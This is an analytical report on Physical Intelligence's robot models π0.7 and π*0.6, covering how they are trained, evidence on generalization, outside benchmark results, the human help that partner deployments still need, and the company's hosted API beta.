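Covariant's fate may be most relevant to the choice between supplying a model and building the whole robot. Amazon designs and operates its own very large fleet of warehouse robots, so it could apply an improvement in the model to all of them at once, while Covariant had to win each customer separately. Physical Intelligence would face the same disadvantage if its largest potential customers developed their own models, which they could do by hiring its researchers.

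## Whether one model can handle new robots and new tasks

Physical Intelligence can sell one model to many companies only if the model works on robots and tasks that were absent from its training data. Researchers call this generalization, and the term also covers new places. A model can generalize well to one of these and poorly to another. It might fold shirts in any bedroom but fail to fold a towel, or fail to fold the same shirts when it controls a heavier pair of arms.

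The company's main evidence is π0.7, a model it presented on 16 April 2026. Its predecessors include π0 and a 2025 model for unfamiliar homes, π0.5, which outputs a description of the next step of a task before the robot attempts it.

### How π0.7 produces a movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters in two parts. The larger part is a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model. It takes in pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt. It can also take in up to six earlier pictures from each camera, spaced a second apart, as a short memory. The model compresses these so that they need no more processing space than a single picture.

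The smaller part, which the researchers call the action expert, has 860 million parameters. It uses the larger part's internal results to generate the next 50 steps of movement, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer prediction, so it can change course two or three times a second.

Physical Intelligence trains the model on recordings of robots at work, with this objective:

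max E[log π(a | o, C)]

Here a is the movement the robot made over the next 50 steps, and o is what its cameras and joint sensors had just recorded. C is the context, meaning everything in the prompt. The model, π, gives each possible movement a probability that depends on o and C. E is the average over all the training data, and max means that training adjusts the model's parameters to make this average as high as possible. The logarithm heavily penalizes the model for treating the recorded movement as nearly impossible. The formula rewards imitating the recorded movement whether or not the robot finished its job.

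A model that learns by imitation can fail when there are several good ways to move. A robot can pick up a mug by the handle or the rim, but a model that predicted the average of those two movements would grasp neither. The action expert avoids this with flow matching, the method π0 already used to turn random numbers into movement.

In training, the software takes a recorded movement a and an equally long list of random numbers ε. It blends them into x = (1 − s)ε + s·a, where s is a random value between 0 and 1. The action expert receives x, s and the larger model's results, and predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction, which serves as an approximate substitute for the log-probability in the formula.

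When the robot is running, the action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in five steps. At each step, it predicts a direction and moves the numbers a fifth of the way. The first prediction points towards a mixture of all the plausible movements. By the later steps, the numbers are closer to one particular grip, so the predictions settle on it. Different starting numbers might have led to a different grip.

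### Learning from bad demonstrations without copying them

Flow matching solves the problem of the mug, where both grips are good. It doesn't help when some of the recordings are bad. Suppose half the recordings labeled "fold the shirt" show careful folding and half show clumsy folding. A model that receives only that instruction does best on the training objective by reproducing the mixture:

π(a | o, "fold the shirt") = ½ π(a | o, careful) + ½ π(a | o, clumsy)

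The robot then drifts between good and bad habits, with mediocre results. Robotics teams usually throw out the poor recordings, which takes a lot of work and wastes data. Ai and colleagues keep them and add labels to the context C. One label gives the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Another is a human's rating of its quality from 1 to 5, and a third marks the stretches where the robot made a mistake. With these labels, the model can learn careful and clumsy folding as separate behaviors.

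When the robot is running, the operator's software prompts it to perform well by setting quality to 5 and mistakes to "false", and by requesting a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached. For dexterous tasks, the software can also strengthen the effect of the labels. The model predicts one movement with the labels and one without them, then shifts the first prediction further away from the second. During training, the researchers left out parts of the prompt at random so that the model can still work when some labels are missing.

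Physical Intelligence tested the labels by training eight versions of the model from scratch on recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts with the robots. Four versions had the labels and four did not, and each group had one version trained on the best 30% of the recordings, one on the best 50%, one on the best 80% and one on all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding poorer recordings could make the model worse. The experiment is well designed and supports the claim that π0.7 can use cheap, messy data. It provides little evidence about new tasks, because it covers a single task that was already in the training data.

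The prompt can also contain subgoal images, pictures of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. A picture of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to hold it, a detail missing from the instruction "open the fridge door." A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these images. The company made it by further training BAGEL, an image generator and editor trained on material from the web, on robot recordings and videos of people. π0.7 then only has to produce the movements that lead from the current camera view to the subgoal image.

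That is much easier to learn, so the researchers included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples to stop the model from depending on them. Generating the images also uses four Nvidia H100 chips in addition to the one that runs π0.7. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate, and the robot needs a new one at least every four seconds.

### One model against specialists

Physical Intelligence had previously got its best results by fine-tuning a separate model for each job. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7, without extra training, against versions of π\*0.6 that the company had improved through practice on four tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding button-up shirts, making espresso and building boxes. π0.7 had about the same success rates and completed more successful attempts per hour with the button-up shirts and the boxes. The researchers found similar results on six other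 dexterous tasks, such as peeling vegetables and changing a trash bag, and on four that required memory, where the specialized models were fine-tuned versions of π0.6.

A customer would benefit from having a single model, which is easier to maintain than a dozen. The result is weaker evidence that the company can skip training specialists, because π0.7's training data included recordings of the π\*0.6 specialists at work. When the researchers removed all the recordings of robots acting on their own, π0.7 did worse on all four of the original tasks, especially in speed. It also did worse on all four when they removed the quality and speed labels. So part of π0.7's skill came from specialists that the company had already paid to train. If every demanding new job needs a specialist first, a general model saves less than the comparison suggests.

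Ai and colleagues do not say how many attempts the robots made in these comparisons. They present most of the results as bar charts, so small differences between bars are weak evidence.

### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual instructions

The researchers next tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. They set up 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, such as tidying objects, moving furniture parts or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed clearly more instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. The score counts each instruction separately, so it overstates how well any model would serve a customer who needs the whole sequence done. If failures were independent, a robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete six in a row only about 53% of the time.

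Robots often ignore instructions and do whatever their training recordings showed in a similar scene. To check for this, the researchers reversed two familiar jobs. In one, the robot had to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the bin meant for dishes. In the other, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of every training recording of that job. The older models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did far better, though it needed the subgoal images for the microwave task. This is some of the more convincing evidence in the paper, because a model that only repeated its recordings would have done the opposite of what it was told.

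### Folding shirts on a robot with no folding data

To test transfer between robots, the company ran π0.7 on two UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial arms with simple two-finger grippers. The company had made most of its laundry recordings on much smaller and lighter arms and none on the UR5e pair, but π0.7 still folded towels and T-shirts. People operating the small robot usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 brought the UR5e grippers straight down, which suits the longer arms better.

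The researchers compared the model with ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all its robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair before. Each made three attempts with no warm-up, starting with a shirt flat on the table, under the same time limit and scoring as the model. An attempt could earn three points for completing the folds and up to three more for neatness, and only a perfect score of six counted as a success.

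| | Average share of points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The success rates are close, but the study is small. Three attempts each make 30 in total, and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the published description must leave something out. Ai and colleagues also do not say how many shirts the robot attempted. If it also attempted 30, an 80% result would fit a true success rate from about 63% to 90%.

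The people were also new to this particular job and would probably have improved within an hour. A company choosing between a robot and an operator would care about how well a practiced operator performs. Still, the comparison does show that the robot's hardware is hard to use, which makes the model's 80% more impressive.

More importantly, the model had already trained on some data from the UR5e pair. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper, describes the pair as one of the least represented robots in the training data. The model had to combine a familiar task with a familiar robot for the first time. A customer with a robot of its own design needs the model to control an unfamiliar one, and Levine has said that the model generally still needs some data from such robots.

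Other tests suggest that transfer gets harder as robots become less alike. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all set a table well on a two-armed robot after learning the task from several other kinds of robot. When the company recorded a task only on the large UR5e pair and tested it on the small arms, π0.5 did badly but π0.6 did well. π0.7 had its clearest lead in putting shirts into a bag, where the model had to go from two small arms to a single large one. Each version has coped with a wider gap than the last, which is encouraging for the company.

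### The air fryer

In the most widely discussed test, a robot had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. When told only to load the sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues found the same pattern with unloading an air fryer and toasting a bagel, while older models did very poorly even with coaching.

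The company then used the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. After that, the robot could load the air fryer without a coach. On five tasks taught this way, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach. Nobody had to record new movements, so teaching a task could become much cheaper, but the model must already be able to perform each step.

Levine described the model's limits in BusinessGhana's news report on the release, *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast,'" he said, but talking the robot through the steps tends to work. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, said an early air fryer experiment succeeded only 5% of the time. The rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task.

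Nobody retrained the robot, so it must already have been capable of the movements. But the team found the successful wording by trying it on the test task, so a customer shouldn't expect 95% success on the first attempt. A customer with no experience of these models might have given up when the success rate was 5%.

### Recombining skills or repeating near matches

Physical Intelligence presents the air fryer as an early sign of compositional generalization, which means combining familiar skills in new ways. After a long search of its own data, the company found two related episodes, both of a robot closing an air fryer. It also found relevant recordings in DROID, an open dataset that features the Franka robot arm. (BusinessGhana counts two episodes in total, one from the company and one from the open dataset.)

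The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* looked more closely at the DROID clip, which shows a Franka arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. With a sweet potato instead of the bottle, that is most of the task. The company says these recordings look "quite different" from what its own robot did. The robot and the setting do differ, but The Decoder is right that the sequence of actions is very similar. People who test language models have the same problem when their questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data.

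Ai and colleagues accept that they cannot say for certain which tasks are new to the model. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because the user gets a working robot either way. That is reasonable for a single task, but the difference is large for a business that hopes to serve every kind of robot. A hundred actions and a hundred objects make 10,000 pairs. If the model needs a near match for each pair, the company has to collect something like 10,000 kinds of recordings, but a few hundred might be enough if the model can recombine what it has learned.

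Levine told BusinessGhana that once a model starts remixing its skills, its capabilities rise "more than linearly with the amount of data". The paper does not measure that relationship on new tasks. Its experiment with increasing amounts of data used T-shirts and shorts, which the model had already learned to fold.

The closest test compared three models on a few short tasks for which the company had collected no data. One model was trained on all the data, one on the data minus a random 20%, and one on the data minus the 20% with the greatest variety of tasks. The model without the varied data did substantially worse than the other two, so variety helps with new tasks in a way that the quantity of data alone does not explain. But the most varied recordings are also the most likely to contain near matches to the new tasks, so the result could reflect either generalization or those near matches.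 A better test would be to remove every recording of an air fryer, train π0.7 again and repeat the experiment.

The reversed tasks are harder to explain as near matches, since the training data pushed the model the other way. π0.7 most likely does some of both, recombining short, common actions and relying on close examples for longer ones. This is consistent with the overall results Ai and colleagues report, with success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Although that is a strong research result, a robot that fails on one attempt in four would usually need more training before a business put it to work.

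### What outside tests have found

The outside tests described here cover π0, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that generates movements as tokens) and π0.5, which developers can download free through the company's openpi code. None of them includes π0.7, the company's latest product. π0.5 is two versions behind it and π0 is three, so the tests are more useful for showing typical weaknesses than for judging π0.7.

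The broadest test comes from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested all three models in it without training them on the simulated tasks. The newer models outperformed the older ones, which supports the company's account of steady progress. The simulator also appears to predict real performance reasonably well, at least for picking up objects, where simulated results had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 trials on real robots. Those trials came from RoboArena, a testing project whose contributors include Levine and Finn.

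Kim and colleagues also found what made the models fail. π0.5 was normally 14% ahead of π0 at picking up objects, but the gap shrank to 1% when the instructions used verbs common in the DROID recordings. The older π0 could make the movements but had trouble with the wording, much as Shi's team later found with the air fryer. π0.5 also did worse when the arm started in an unusual position. Its success rate fell to 2% when the camera on the robot's wrist was covered and to 20% when the other camera was covered. Changes in lighting made little difference. A factory can control the arm's starting position and keep the cameras clean, so these weaknesses are manageable there but more serious in a home.

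Two tests from November 2026 produced much lower scores. In *Atomic Policy* (2026), a simulated arm had 40 seconds to pick up an object and put it within 5 centimeters of another. π0.5 succeeded in 3% of 200 attempts with no extra training. MolmoBot, a rival model trained in simulation, succeeded in 37% of the same attempts. *MESA* (2026) reports even less success in another simulator, where π0.5 completed 1.8% of the intermediate steps, π0 0.6% and π0-FAST 0.2%. *MESA* concludes that these scores were too low to rank the models.

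The test favored MolmoBot because Physical Intelligence trains its models mainly on real robots, and a simulated kitchen looks and behaves differently. Fine-tuning should have removed much of that disadvantage, but *Atomic Policy* reports that π0.5 reached only 7.5% after training for the task. That score rests on just 20 test scenes, but it suggests that a general model may need a lot of work before it can handle an unfamiliar setting, which is the work that customers hope to avoid.

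High scores can also mislead. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which introduced the rival model, concluded that two popular simulated tests, SIMPLER and LIBERO, mostly measure how familiar a model is with particular objects and scenes. Tests on real robots avoid that problem but tend to be small. For instance, *MolmoAct2* (2026) compared its own model with π0 on five tasks in a real kitchen, with three object arrangements per task.

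The field has no agreed way to compare π0.7 with its rivals. Skild reports that S1 succeeds at 66% of tasks it has not seen, and Figure reported 56% in unfamiliar homes. Both figures are close to π0.7's 60% to 80%, but each company chose its own tasks and scored its own robots.

Physical Intelligence also lists robots that outside companies run on its models, including kitchen, dairy and laundry robots and a wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck with nobody inside the loader. The range is impressive, since a wheel loader has almost nothing in common with a pair of small arms. But these companies first fine-tune the model by collecting demonstrations, training on them, testing on the robot and using the failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence has not published how much data each company needed, or how a model trained from scratch would have done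 with the same data, so it is hard to tell how much of the wheel loader's skill comes from the shared model.

### The shortage of robot data

Some roboticists doubt that this approach can produce a general robot at all. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the warehouse robotics company Ambi Robotics, wrote in a 2025 article in *Science Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have nothing comparable to learn from. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful now and collecting data as they work, which is closer to Skild's strategy than to Physical Intelligence's.

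Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, raised a different objection in an essay published in September 2025. People depend on touch for skilled work with their hands, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Video does not record what these receptors sense. Brooks therefore expects humanoid robots that learn from video to fall short of human dexterity, however much video their makers collect.

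Collecting more data addresses Goldberg's objection better than Brooks's. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that Generalist, which also builds models for many kinds of robots, had gathered more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026. That is about 57 years, or less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years. The ratio is only a rough guide, because an hour of handling objects and an hour of reading contain different amounts of information. But Generalist's results suggest that robots can become much more capable long before they close the gap. The average success rate on several simple tasks rose from 64% with Generalist's first model to 99% with its second.

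Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, came out in August 2026 and learns from large amounts of data on people handling objects. A person can show it a new task once, using a pair of simple hand-held grippers for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot attempts the task without further training. In one demonstration, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Li notes that such a short demonstration cannot teach a robot how to grasp, so the model must already have had nearly all of the skill. As with the air fryer, the training data may have included tasks close to the ones demonstrated.

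Physical Intelligence also uses human video, and in December 2025 it reported that its models get better at transferring skills from videos of people to robots as the models grow. The training data for both π0.7 and the model that generates its subgoal images includes video filmed from a person's point of view. Ai and colleagues did not test π0.7 without this video, so its contribution is unknown.

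The case for learning from robots' own experience is stronger, because the researchers measured what happened without it. In the comparison with the specialists, removing the recordings of robots acting on their own made π0.7 worse on all four tasks. Robots can produce this data without an operator guiding every movement, and it includes the slips and recoveries that careful human demonstrations leave out. It is still slow to collect, because robots have to perform the tasks in real time.

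Neither source supplies a sense of touch. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions, yet it can do tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as peeling vegetables, tamping coffee and folding cloth. That counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, that a robot without touch could do little skilled work. But in these tasks, a wrist camera can show most of what is going wrong. Inserting a cable would be a fairer test because the fingers hide the plug, but the π0.7 paper does not include that task.

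General-purpose AI models may offer a way around the shortage. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was remarkably good. If models like Astra can control robots well, their makers could compete with Physical Intelligence while collecting far less robot data.

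Speed is the main obstacle for now. *MESA* also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, on simulated two-armed tasks, and it typically took 13 times as long to respond as the robot took to move. Such delays are acceptable when painting, but a robot holding a slipping plate needs a response in a fraction of a second. π0.7 can respond in about 40 to 130 milliseconds. A general-purpose model could choose the steps, much as a human coach did with the air fryer, and a faster model like π0.7 could carry them out.

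## How much human help the robots still need at customers' sites

A robot that succeeds almost every time can still cost more than the worker it replaces, because somebody has to be ready for the times it fails. According to an index of how well robots can do American jobs, built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of them. The investor Palihapitiya (2026) points out in *Physical AI* that the index measures cost per unit of work, so a robot that needs less human help is cheaper even at the same purchase price.

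### Why rare failures add up

Take a robot that packs 165 items an hour, the pace reported for one of Physical Intelligence's partners. It handles 1,320 items in an eight-hour shift. With a 95% success rate it fails 66 times, with 99% about 13 times, and with 99.9% once or twice. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, a benchmark that runs models on real robots, uses a related measure, the mean time between failures or assists:

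time between failures = average time per item ÷ failure rate

This robot spends about 22 seconds on each item. At 95% success, someone has to step in every seven minutes, which leaves little time for another job. At 99% the gap is 36 minutes, and at 99.9% it is six hours.

Established warehouse robots are already near the top of that range. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, estimates from interviews with roboticists that commercial picking and unloading robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Those robots do simple work in places designed around them. Robots are far less reliable at newer, more delicate tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average in the "Robot Olympics", a set of difficult challenges that includes turning a key in a lock.

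### Folding laundry and packing orders

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published accounts by two partners, Weave Robotics and Ultra, of how its π0.6 model was working at their customers' sites. The partners know the daily work better than Physical Intelligence does, but both sell these robots, so they have reason to present them well.

Weave's robot folds clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists take over when a fold is going wrong. Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned for the job. The version whose pre-training also included Weave's recordings needed 50% fewer interventions per load. It also had 42% fewer missed grasps, which Weave counts only when the robot misses at least twice in a row.

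Halving the interventions is a large gain, but how much help the robots still need depends on the starting number, which Weave does not give. The chart's scale goes up to 20 interventions per load. If Weave drew the scale to fit the taller bar, its specialists probably still stepped in several times per load after the improvement. New Atlas reports that Isaac 0, Weave's first home robot, folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes with "a blend of autonomy and teleoperation". If the laundromat robot takes about as long, a specialist may step in about every ten minutes.

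Local television visited the laundromat a few months earlier. In Hod's *Clothes-folding robot joins San Francisco laundry business’s workforce*, a worker at Tumble, the laundry service that uses the robot, said it took about two minutes per item. Tumble's chief executive, who said the robot was saving time, hoped to cut the price of a bag from $55 to $35. The owner of Seabreeze Cleaners reported 10% to 15% more business, which he attributed to curiosity about the robot. That benefit would fade if such robots became common. NBC Palm Springs ran the same story on 10 December 2025 as *Clothes-folding robot joins San Francisco laundry service, boosting business and curiosity* (2025), so the two-minute figure may describe an older model than the February results do.

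Ultra packs online orders in warehouses across the United States. It published a continuous video of one robot packing real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Ultra reports that each model from π0 to π0.6 brought a clear improvement. π0.6 follows short instructions more reliably, so Ultra can split packing into small steps and arrange them to suit each customer. It also recovers better from unusual problems. Adding Ultra's own data to pre-training raised throughput further. The charts include 95% confidence intervals, which is more than most robotics companies provide. However, the throughput axis starts at 125 items an hour, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

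RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* attributes two more figures to Sergey Levine, a 92% autonomy rate for the laundry robot and 165 items an hour for the packing robot. The partners' accounts give neither figure, and their charts have no printed values, though 165 fits Ultra's throughput chart, which has a scale from 125 to 175. Both figures are plausible, but RoboHorizon is the only source for them.

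The partners also leave out most of what a buyer would need to calculate the savings, including how many sites and hours the results cover, the cost per item, and how fast people do the same work. Ultra does not explain how it chose the shift in the video. If it picked its best one, the 96.4% figure understates how much help the robots need on an ordinary shift.

Outside tests suggest that the difference in speed is large. Arkhangelskiy had four open models move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins with a Franka arm. The best was about seven times slower than a person operating the same arm by remote control. π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 did better than the other two, but their results were too close to rank one above the other. Weave and Ultra used a newer model than π0.5, so their robots may do better. But a person working with bare hands would usually be faster than one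 operating an arm remotely, so the gap with an ordinary warehouse worker could be wider.

Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, but that recovers only part of the lost output. At a third of human speed, 20 hours equals 6.7 hours of a person's work, less than one shift, and at a tenth it equals two hours. A robot that works through the night also needs somebody available to help it.

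### How Recap turns practice into fewer failures

Both partners fine-tuned π0.6 the usual way, by training it to imitate demonstrations. Three months earlier, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) had presented Recap, a method that also lets a robot learn from its own attempts.

Recap addresses a weakness of training robots by imitation. A robot that copies people will sometimes put its gripper slightly in the wrong place. This leaves the object in a position that the demonstrations rarely include, so the next movement is more likely to go wrong. According to *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's post accompanying the paper, this is why it is very hard to get a robot to succeed every time, even though it is not hard to get it to succeed half the time.

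Each round of Recap has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second, smaller model learns from the recordings to predict how far the robot is from finishing. This is the value function.
3. The main model trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with a label that marks each movement as better or worse than expected.

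The scoring in the second step is simple. Every time step costs one point, finishing the job costs nothing more, and failing brings a large penalty. For a job that is going well, the value V is therefore minus the number of steps the robot still needs. The researchers then calculate an "advantage" for each movement by comparing the values before and after it:

A = (points over the next 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before)

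Fifty steps last one second. Suppose the robot is about to pick up a portafilter, the metal basket with a handle that holds the coffee in an espresso machine, and the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If it predicts 900 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot grips the handle at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250. The grip gets the blame, even though the robot may not fail until several seconds later, when the portafilter will not fit into the machine. (The real system rescales these numbers to between −1 and 0.)

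A movement gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold, which the researchers usually set so that about 40% of the robot's recorded behavior passes. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify positive movements. π0.7's labels for speed and quality follow the same principle. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the experts correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent, so they use corrections mainly for large mistakes and rely on practice to improve speed and finer details.

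The paper measures throughput as the number of successful completions per hour:

| Task | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success below 90% |
| Double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
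| Box assembly | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at both folding and labeling |

These are large gains from a modest amount of practice, although box assembly got slower after the first round before it improved. A 90% success rate would still be poor for a packing line if every failure needed a person. But most of the box failures happened because the robot reached its ten-minute limit, and it might have finished those boxes later without help. A success rate can therefore understate how independently a robot works, or overstate it if people reset the work between attempts.

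The company also ran the robots for long stretches. One took more than two hours to fold 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. That is well over two minutes per item, close to what the worker at Tumble described. Another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours according to the paper, but for 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., according to the company's post.

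A more important inconsistency appears in a test of whether Recap could remove one specific mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The robot succeeded 97% of the time, which the main text attributes to practice without human corrections. But the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. If the researchers used those attempts, removing the mistake took much more expert labor than the main text implies.

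Recap still needs people to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. If each box attempt lasted the full ten minutes, the two rounds took 320 robot-hours, with an expert watching for 120 of them. A factory that builds the same box all year could easily justify that time, but one that changes its packaging every month might not. π0.7 later matched the specialist models trained with Recap without extra training, although it had learned from recordings of them at work.

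Nomagic, another warehouse robotics company, uses a VLA more narrowly, for the most common situations in which its existing robots get stuck and call for help. According to Fortune (2026), Nomagic reports that this roughly halved the interventions its robots needed in live operation, and its first customer, the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron, now runs autonomous night shifts. The relative reduction in interventions is about the same as Weave's, but Nomagic's system does not need a general model for the routine part of the job.

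### How many robots one person could cover

Ultra's 96.4% leaves 3.6% of the shift for human help. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so a remote worker would be helping the robot for about 17 of them. In theory, the number of robots that one worker can cover is:

robots per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − autonomy rate)

That gives 27 robots at 96.4%. At the 92% reported for the laundry robot, the help takes 38 minutes per shift and the limit is 12 robots. These figures depend on several assumptions:

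- Ultra's 96.4% is a share of working time. Weave's chart defines autonomy that way, but Ultra gives no definition.
- The shift in the video is typical.
- The worker takes no breaks and helps one robot at a time.
- No two robots need help at once, and the worker responds instantly.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Robots fail at random moments, so one will sometimes get stuck while the worker is busy with another. A standard queueing model, first developed for a repairer who looks after several machines, gives an idea of the effect. It assumes that failures are independent of each other, that the time between failures and the time needed to fix them both vary randomly, and that the worker takes calls in order. With N robots, and r as the ratio of help time to running time (0.036 ÷ 0.964), the share of time in which no robot needs help is:

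P = 1 ÷ Σ [N! ÷ (N − k)!] rᵏ, summed from k = 0 to N

The other figures follow from that share:

| Robots per worker | Share of time the worker is busy | Share of time each robot waits for help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 68% | 5.3% |
| 27 | 87% | 11% |

If one worker looks after 27 robots, about three are idle at any moment, waiting for help. With ten robots there is very little waiting, but the labor cost per robot rises to a tenth of the worker's wages.

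Response time further reduces the number of robots one worker can supervise. A worker might need 30 seconds to open the cameras and understand what went wrong before spending another 30 seconds fixing it. If Ultra's 3.6% counts only the time under human control, each call then takes the worker twice as long as that figure implies. The theoretical limit drops from 27 robots to 14, and a worker with ten robots is busy 64% of the time. The autonomy rate therefore understates the burden of short, frequent interruptions. One 17-minute stoppage and 35 half-minute stoppages both give a rate of 96.4%, but the worker has to switch attention 35 times to handle the short ones.

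Many robots may also fail at once. If a warehouse starts using a new kind of bag that the model cannot grip, every robot running the model will have trouble with it. The customer also still needs someone on site, because a remote worker cannot pick up an item that has fallen out of the robot's reach. For these reasons, five to ten robots per worker is a more cautious planning figure than 27 until Ultra or another operator publishes its actual staffing levels.

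Even a modest ratio may be good enough for a business. Weave's newer home robot, Isaac 1, costs $7,999 or $449 a month, and a person can take over remotely for difficult tasks, according to *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026). If it worked for an hour a day at 92% autonomy, it would need 2.4 hours of help a month. At an assumed $25 an hour, that help would cost $60, or 13% of the subscription. Weave has not published Isaac 1's autonomy rate, and the cost would rise if most owners ran their robots at the same time of day.

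### The deployments shown in October 2026

When Physical Intelligence opened its API beta in October 2026, it showed videos of robots doing a much wider range of jobs. One video, played at double speed, shows a wheel loader working on a commercial job in Utah with no one in the cab. The loader belongs to Actor, a company that automates heavy machinery. Physical Intelligence does not say whether someone is supervising it remotely. That matters more for a loader than for a robot in a laundromat, because a loader's mistake can injure someone or damage a truck.

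Almond's two-armed robot, Axol, deburrs metal spacers that are used in Axol itself, and Almond eventually wants the robot to build copies of itself. Physical Intelligence had worked closely with Actor, but it left Almond to use the API independently to find out whether a customer could make progress without help. Almond needed only four days, which is encouraging for Physical Intelligence because it cannot send engineers to every customer. The video plays at normal speed, so viewers can at least judge the robot's pace.

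The videos of the wheel loader and the deburring robot are demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence has published no success rate, length of run or number of interventions for either machine. A buyer cannot work out from a video alone how many staff the robots would need. Some of the early deployments also had network problems. Weave and Ultra were still partners in October, eight months after their first accounts, which suggests that their robots are useful enough to keep running, but Physical Intelligence did not publish newer autonomy rates for them.

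## Whether developers will pay for a hosted robot model

Weave and Ultra deployed their robots by working closely with Physical Intelligence. With about sixty staff, the company cannot do that for every customer, so it built the Pi API, which lets developers adapt its latest models themselves. The API has been in beta since 13 October 2026. It is the first product Physical Intelligence could sell in the same form to many companies, so it is the best early test of whether they will pay.

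### How a developer uses the API

A developer joins a waitlist and, according to TMTPost, has to explain what the robot is meant to do. Once accepted, the developer records demonstrations on the robot, uploads them and starts fine-tuning the model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The robot then sends its camera images over the internet to the fine-tuned model, which sends back the movements to make. In this arrangement, called hosted inference, the model runs on the supplier's computers instead of the robot's.

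The developer tests the robot and uses its failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence's examples from its partners include an inside-out garment and an ingredient that would not stay in the scoop. A laundry company whose robot failed on inside-out clothes could record people turning them the right way out, retrain the model and test again.

A hosted robot model is attractive largely because somebody else runs the training. *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* (Li, 2026), an article on robot APIs from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, estimates that perhaps a thousand people in China can make real use of the training tools for open robot models. That is a journalist's guess, but it explains why a company that is good at making robot arms might prefer to rent this skill. Chen Xiangyu, a robotics graduate student, told TMTPost that the gateway, logging and billing are much like those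 of a language-model API. Chen thinks the hard part is building a model that still works after customers have fine-tuned it on their own data for their own robots.

Physical Intelligence has not published a price, its contracts or the number of paying users. Its launch post shows robots from about twenty companies, but some are long-standing partners and others had early access, so their inclusion doesn't show that they pay. The company reportedly still had no revenue two weeks after the launch, so the early users may have had free access or not yet been billed.

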